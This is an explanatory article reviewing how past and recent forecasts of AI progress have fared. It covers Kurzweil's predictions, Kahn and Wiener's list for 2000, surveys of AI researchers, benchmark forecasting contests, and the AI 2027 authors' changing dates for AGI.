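The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. AGI researchers are the most likely to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which group is most accurate.

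AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains what was wrong with the comparison of failed predictions. Suppose that in 1990, and again in 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, both sets of ten-year predictions and the 20-year predictions from 1990 had failed. Two-thirds of the failures would then be ten-year predictions and none would be 30-year ones, even though people's habits had not changed. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter-range, on average, than the whole collection. If they are not, later forecasters have probably made fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones did.

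AI Impacts also cleaned the data, mainly by removing duplicates and survey results, which left 65 predictions. All six predictions from before 1980 had waits shorter than the median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by luck is (½)⁶, or 1.6%, so the early forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits.

Forecasters in different decades have predicted similar waits for AI, which could be reasonable even though it looks as though they learned nothing in between. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median forecast about 23 years ahead, until the year it arrives. AI Impacts makes the same general point and regards the similar waits as only weak evidence against the forecasters.

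The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. People with exciting views are also more likely to publish them. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the dates in public statements are earlier than those in surveys by less than a decade.

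These biases all skew the collection towards early dates. Yet Armstrong and Sotala put its median date at 2030, and AI Impacts puts it at 2037. Among the predictions made since 2000, the median for AI researchers who don't work on AGI was 2051. If the forecasters who now expect AGI before 2030 are right, at least half of the predictions in the collection will have been too late.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

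Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than most forecasters. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several groups have since graded his predictions.

| Assessor | Year described | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly right) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
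| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would probably come true within a year or two. Armstrong split the chapter containing the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. A Youtopia group gave harsher marks, but it worked without those precautions, so its marks are less reliable.

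Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the 42% from Armstrong's volunteers. Only 8% of Kurzweil's predictions are in his "essentially correct" category, which covers those that came true late, and the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

Most of the gap seems to come from differences in how loosely the assessors read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing iPods that people clipped to their sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. For his prediction that people would typically carry or wear at least a dozen networked computers, he counted the separate processors inside each device. A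 reader in 1999 would probably have expected something else. In his instructions, Armstrong stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone in 1999 planning for the future.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but thought local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), had marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50% if it counts as two predictions, and zero if it counts as one that must be entirely right.

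The volunteers may have made mistakes too. Another commenter suggested that the volunteers didn't know about some of the newest products, and Kurzweil accused his critics of the same thing. For example, displays that project images onto the eye existed in 2009, though few people had seen one.

Exponential growth can make a prediction hard to grade. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil thought he was only a few years out. The fastest machine in late 2010 had about an eighth of the predicted speed, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. The prediction was far off in speed but only about three years off in date, and the error in years is what matters for a forecast of when something will happen.

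Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and none was a simple yes-or-no guess. There is no agreed baseline for this score, and a cautious forecaster can easily score higher. In Dan Luu's *futurist predictions*, a comparison of several forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan scores 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Armstrong and colleagues were less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own predictions. They advise paying more attention to his model of steady exponential trends than to his personal judgement.

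The predictions for 2019 did much worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and found half of them outright false. They were unanimous about five, which they all judged false. All five concerned virtual reality, such as a convincing artificial sense of touch or phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Kurzweil had also expected chips made from carbon nanotubes, but chips are still made from silicon. He did better on software. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition and live translation had only recently become good enough to match Kurzweil's description. The commenter added that few people in 1999 would have believed his forecast that neural networks would be widely used.

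### Kurzweil's 2029 in late 2026

Kurzweil's most important prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it. He later wrote that if a computer did not pass until 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", since his critics thought he was wrong by centuries.

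He may not need the extra four years. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time, then choose which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, people chose it 73% of the time. That is well above the 30% Turing predicted for 2000, though it came about 25 years late.

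The rules of the bet are much stricter. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so they have far more time to find weaknesses. A system that can keep up a character for five minutes could fail, especially since AI companies usually train their models to say that they are AI. Still, 2029 now looks like a reasonable date for a computer to pass even this version of the test, and it could happen sooner.

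The date seems less likely to be right if it means AI that can do nearly everything a person can. It agrees with the reported view of Google DeepMind's founder, but is 21 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute experts' median forecast for strictly defined AGI.

Even a correct date would only partly support Kurzweil's method, because computing is still much more expensive than he forecast. AI companies partly made up for the higher price by spending billions of dollars on far larger machines, and he had said little about how much computing they would buy.

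### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in a 2002 article, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, compared with less than half in every other field.

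In computing and communications, Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers, video recorders, widespread use of computers in business, and pagers that might become two-way pocket phones. In other fields, they expected people to hibernate for short periods, live in permanent bases on the Moon and under the sea, light large areas at night with artificial moons, and dig mines with nuclear explosives.

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to components that kept getting cheaper and better for decades. Once chips are cheap enough, many companies can try to build a pocket phone, and it doesn't matter much which of them succeeds. No comparable trend was making Moon bases cheaper. This is good evidence for basing long-range forecasts on measured trends where they exist, but it comes from a single list by two people, Kahn and Wiener, who could not have been sure in 1967 that the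 trend would last.

The 1967 forecast of pocket phones is weaker evidence for forecasts of human-level AI. Engineers in 1967 knew roughly what a pocket phone had to do and how to build a large one, so they mainly needed smaller and cheaper parts. Nobody knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, even a large and expensive one. Kurzweil's record is similar. His dates for computing speed were only a few years out, but his forecasts of what people would do with the computers were often wrong.

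Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, because it takes a known kind of work and the efforts of thousands of engineers average out, as they do in Moore's law. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when it will come. Many forecasters who used computing power to predict when AI would arrive assumed, without argument, that grind would be enough.

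Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had then been seeking for about 150 years. A forecaster in 2012 could have made a fair estimate of what computing would cost in 2026, but could not have used it to predict when such a proof would be found.

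## How have AI forecasts made since 2020 turned out?

Since 2020, forecasters have often predicted the score AI systems would reach on a named test by a fixed date, so others can check the forecasts within a year or two. Most of these forecasts were too low. The best-known exceptions came from company heads.

### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The table compares the median forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

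| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. The benchmark was only a few months old, so they had almost no trend to extrapolate from. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

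The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the second half of 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 80 experts. On four questions about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave, on average, a 9.7% chance that AI would progress as fast as it did, and the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

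The experts' advantage was specific to AI. Across all the tournament questions that the organisers could grade by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The surveys ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, of 352 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a later one, of 2,778. Between the two, a different team asked a similar question, which Horowitz (2022) described in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

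| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 (Horowitz) | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The date barely moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included ChatGPT's release. The 2019 team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for that change to be statistically significant, but their answers give no sign that they anticipated the next few years.

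Nobody can grade these dates yet, and their exact values mean less than they seem to. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job, yet the two answers are 69 years apart. (Both had moved earlier since 2022, which is why AI Impacts described the drop as one to five decades.)

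*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the method of combining answers also affects the forecast. Each researcher gives only three combinations of a year and a probability, so the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of machines reaching the level by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 is the 50% date. The median is 40%, so an analyst who used medians would report a later date.

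### Twenty-eight years early

One of the researchers' predictions can already be checked. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

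A panel of 339 experts came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year, so the forecast gave only a small chance of it happening in 2026.

Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, had put the chance of the breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, which benchmarks test, and having a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala made the same distinction, between grind and insight. Todd found few people who had predicted the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

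### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and their forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 is the level that human experts set.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
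|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was easier to get right than the table suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, so anyone who answered after that had to foresee a rise from 24% rather than 2%. The same model raised the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%.

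These forecasters were also an unusual group. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Although they expected such fast progress, they underestimated scores on two of the five benchmarks by more than ten points. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated Cybench scores partly because some of them ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the test looked. They overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because some of them expected a quick climb to the benchmark's ceiling of roughly 90%.

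Their revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many of them also underestimated growth, assuming that revenue would grow two- to threefold when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion.

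### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the year, including one for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes about half the time.

The longest horizon then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

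In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very imprecise, but half of the doublings Cotra had expected on the way to 24 hours in December had apparently happened in the first weeks of the year. On 5 March she wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

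Whether a plain trend line beat expert judgement depends on which trend line. The table starts from five hours in November 2025 and applies each doubling time that METR had estimated by the end of January.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 41 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 112 hours |

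Cotra improved on the long-run trend line by adjusting the forecast in the right direction, but her adjustment was too small. Either of the recent trend lines would have implied a larger one. The long-run line was too slow because it averaged a slow early period with a faster recent one. A forecaster who uses only the newest data avoids that problem but has to estimate the slope from a handful of models.

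On METR's longer tasks, the best model in its November results had a horizon of about 40 hours. That is far above 24 hours and near the top of Cotra's January range, but well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the middle line may turn out to be the best of the three.

### Todd's review of 18 months

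In October 2026 Todd assessed how forecasts by different groups over the previous 18 months had turned out. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, so Todd suggests that when they predict something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months.

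He graded himself as well. The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Todd | 6 hours | On track in October |
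| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd | $225 billion a year | Perhaps too high |

Todd traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth of 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster growth continued. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equal progress. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles a model's odds of success, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect a model at 10% to reach 12% next.

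Todd's review is good evidence that people underestimated AI in this period, but weaker evidence about who will be right next. Progress was unusually fast, so the grading favours anyone who habitually predicts early dates. The questions also overlap, so a single surprise about coding or mathematics can make several answers wrong at once. Todd's ranking of the groups might well be different after 18 months of stagnation.

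### Dates that were too early

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. It also marks as missed a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only one, about Olympiad gold, came true. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

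Amodei's forecast fits Todd's correction quite well. Even at Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to use its own tools, AI wrote a little over 80% of the adopted code in May 2026, 14 months after he made the forecast. Coding agents became a large business at about the same time. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Altman's forecast also seems to have been about a year too early, at least for programmers.

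Self-driving cars took far longer than the correction allows. In July 2020 Musk said he was confident that Tesla would complete the basic functions of full autonomy that year, meaning a car that needs no human driver anywhere. Tesla opened a taxi service in June 2025, but it covered only part of one city and had an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had carried passengers in part of Phoenix since 2020 in cars with no one in the front seats, so the problem was expanding a working service to more places. Driverless cars must also be far more reliable than coding agents, which are useful even if they fail one time in five because someone can check their work before using it. A car that fails on even one journey in a thousand isn't safe to leave unsupervised.

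Anthropic's most ambitious forecast, that AI will be as capable as a Nobel laureate in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly disprove it by mid-2027. The paper's more modest forecast was AI that succeeds more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. METR's November results showed a horizon of about a working week, which suggests that even this well-informed forecast was too cautious about task length.

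Sceptics who predicted a collapse have done worse. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked claims by Zitron, a widely cited critic. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that large technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and another 30% in the first half of 2026. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 15% and then 23% over the same periods.

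People on both sides also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. About one outcome in ten should fall outside a forecaster's 90% ranges, but in Steinhardt's contest two of the four did. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who collected dated AI forecasts from readers of his website, also found overconfidence on all sides.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he had written an imagined history of the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake it for a slightly garbled account of what really happened. That praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, but OpenAI was impressed enough to hire Kokotajlo.

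Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many newspapers reported it as the date the group expected. His median was 2028, because he gave more weight to later years than to earlier ones, and Lifland's was 2031. The table tracks their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What moved them |
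|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Estimates based on benchmarks and time horizons |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in their model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A new model; progress slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

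The April 2026 revision was a response to the same evidence that had surprised Cotra. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the threshold for an automated coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

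In August the group moved its dates only slightly, but added a method that doesn't need a time horizon at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's figures were:

1. Uplift is 2 today, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
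2. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 must reach 19.
3. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, the wait is 21 months, until about May 2028.

This threshold is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but the starting point is less certain because it relies heavily on employees' reports of their own productivity.

Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expected AI to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, including one at the end of 2027 that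 assumed no further acceleration.

Revising in both directions is a healthy sign. A forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it immediately. But Kokotajlo's median moved almost three years later in nine months and then back again in ten, and much of the last move came from a single report whose key figure is partly a matter of judgement. A reader should treat any of these dates as accurate to within a few years at best. (The forecasts since August also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, which the older ones didn't do consistently.)

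The scenario has held up better than the revisions might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated about 20 months after the scenario's publication. That would take about 31 months (until late 2027) at 65% of the predicted pace, or about 27 months (until mid-2027) at 75%.

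AI 2027 overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened as far as its authors know.

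### From benchmark scores to transformation

A person can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when AI will transform society. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose work on explosive growth appears above, as an example. Much of their disagreement is over what a high score means. Erdil has argued that the wait will be several decades, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do.

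RE-Bench shows why these forecasts are hard to judge. Models now beat the human baseline on this benchmark, which was designed to measure progress towards automating AI research. But each of its problems is self-contained and gives quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and several jobs at once.

Forecasts of real-world effects have been less reliable, with errors in both directions. The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. People who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 mostly agreed on that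 forecast, so its success doesn't favour either view.

The speed-up of AI research would be a more useful test, because the two sides expect different values for it soon. *AI 2027* depends on this speed-up, while a slower future doesn't. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that it was behind the scenario's schedule. By November, after METR's report, their group judged that it was five months ahead.
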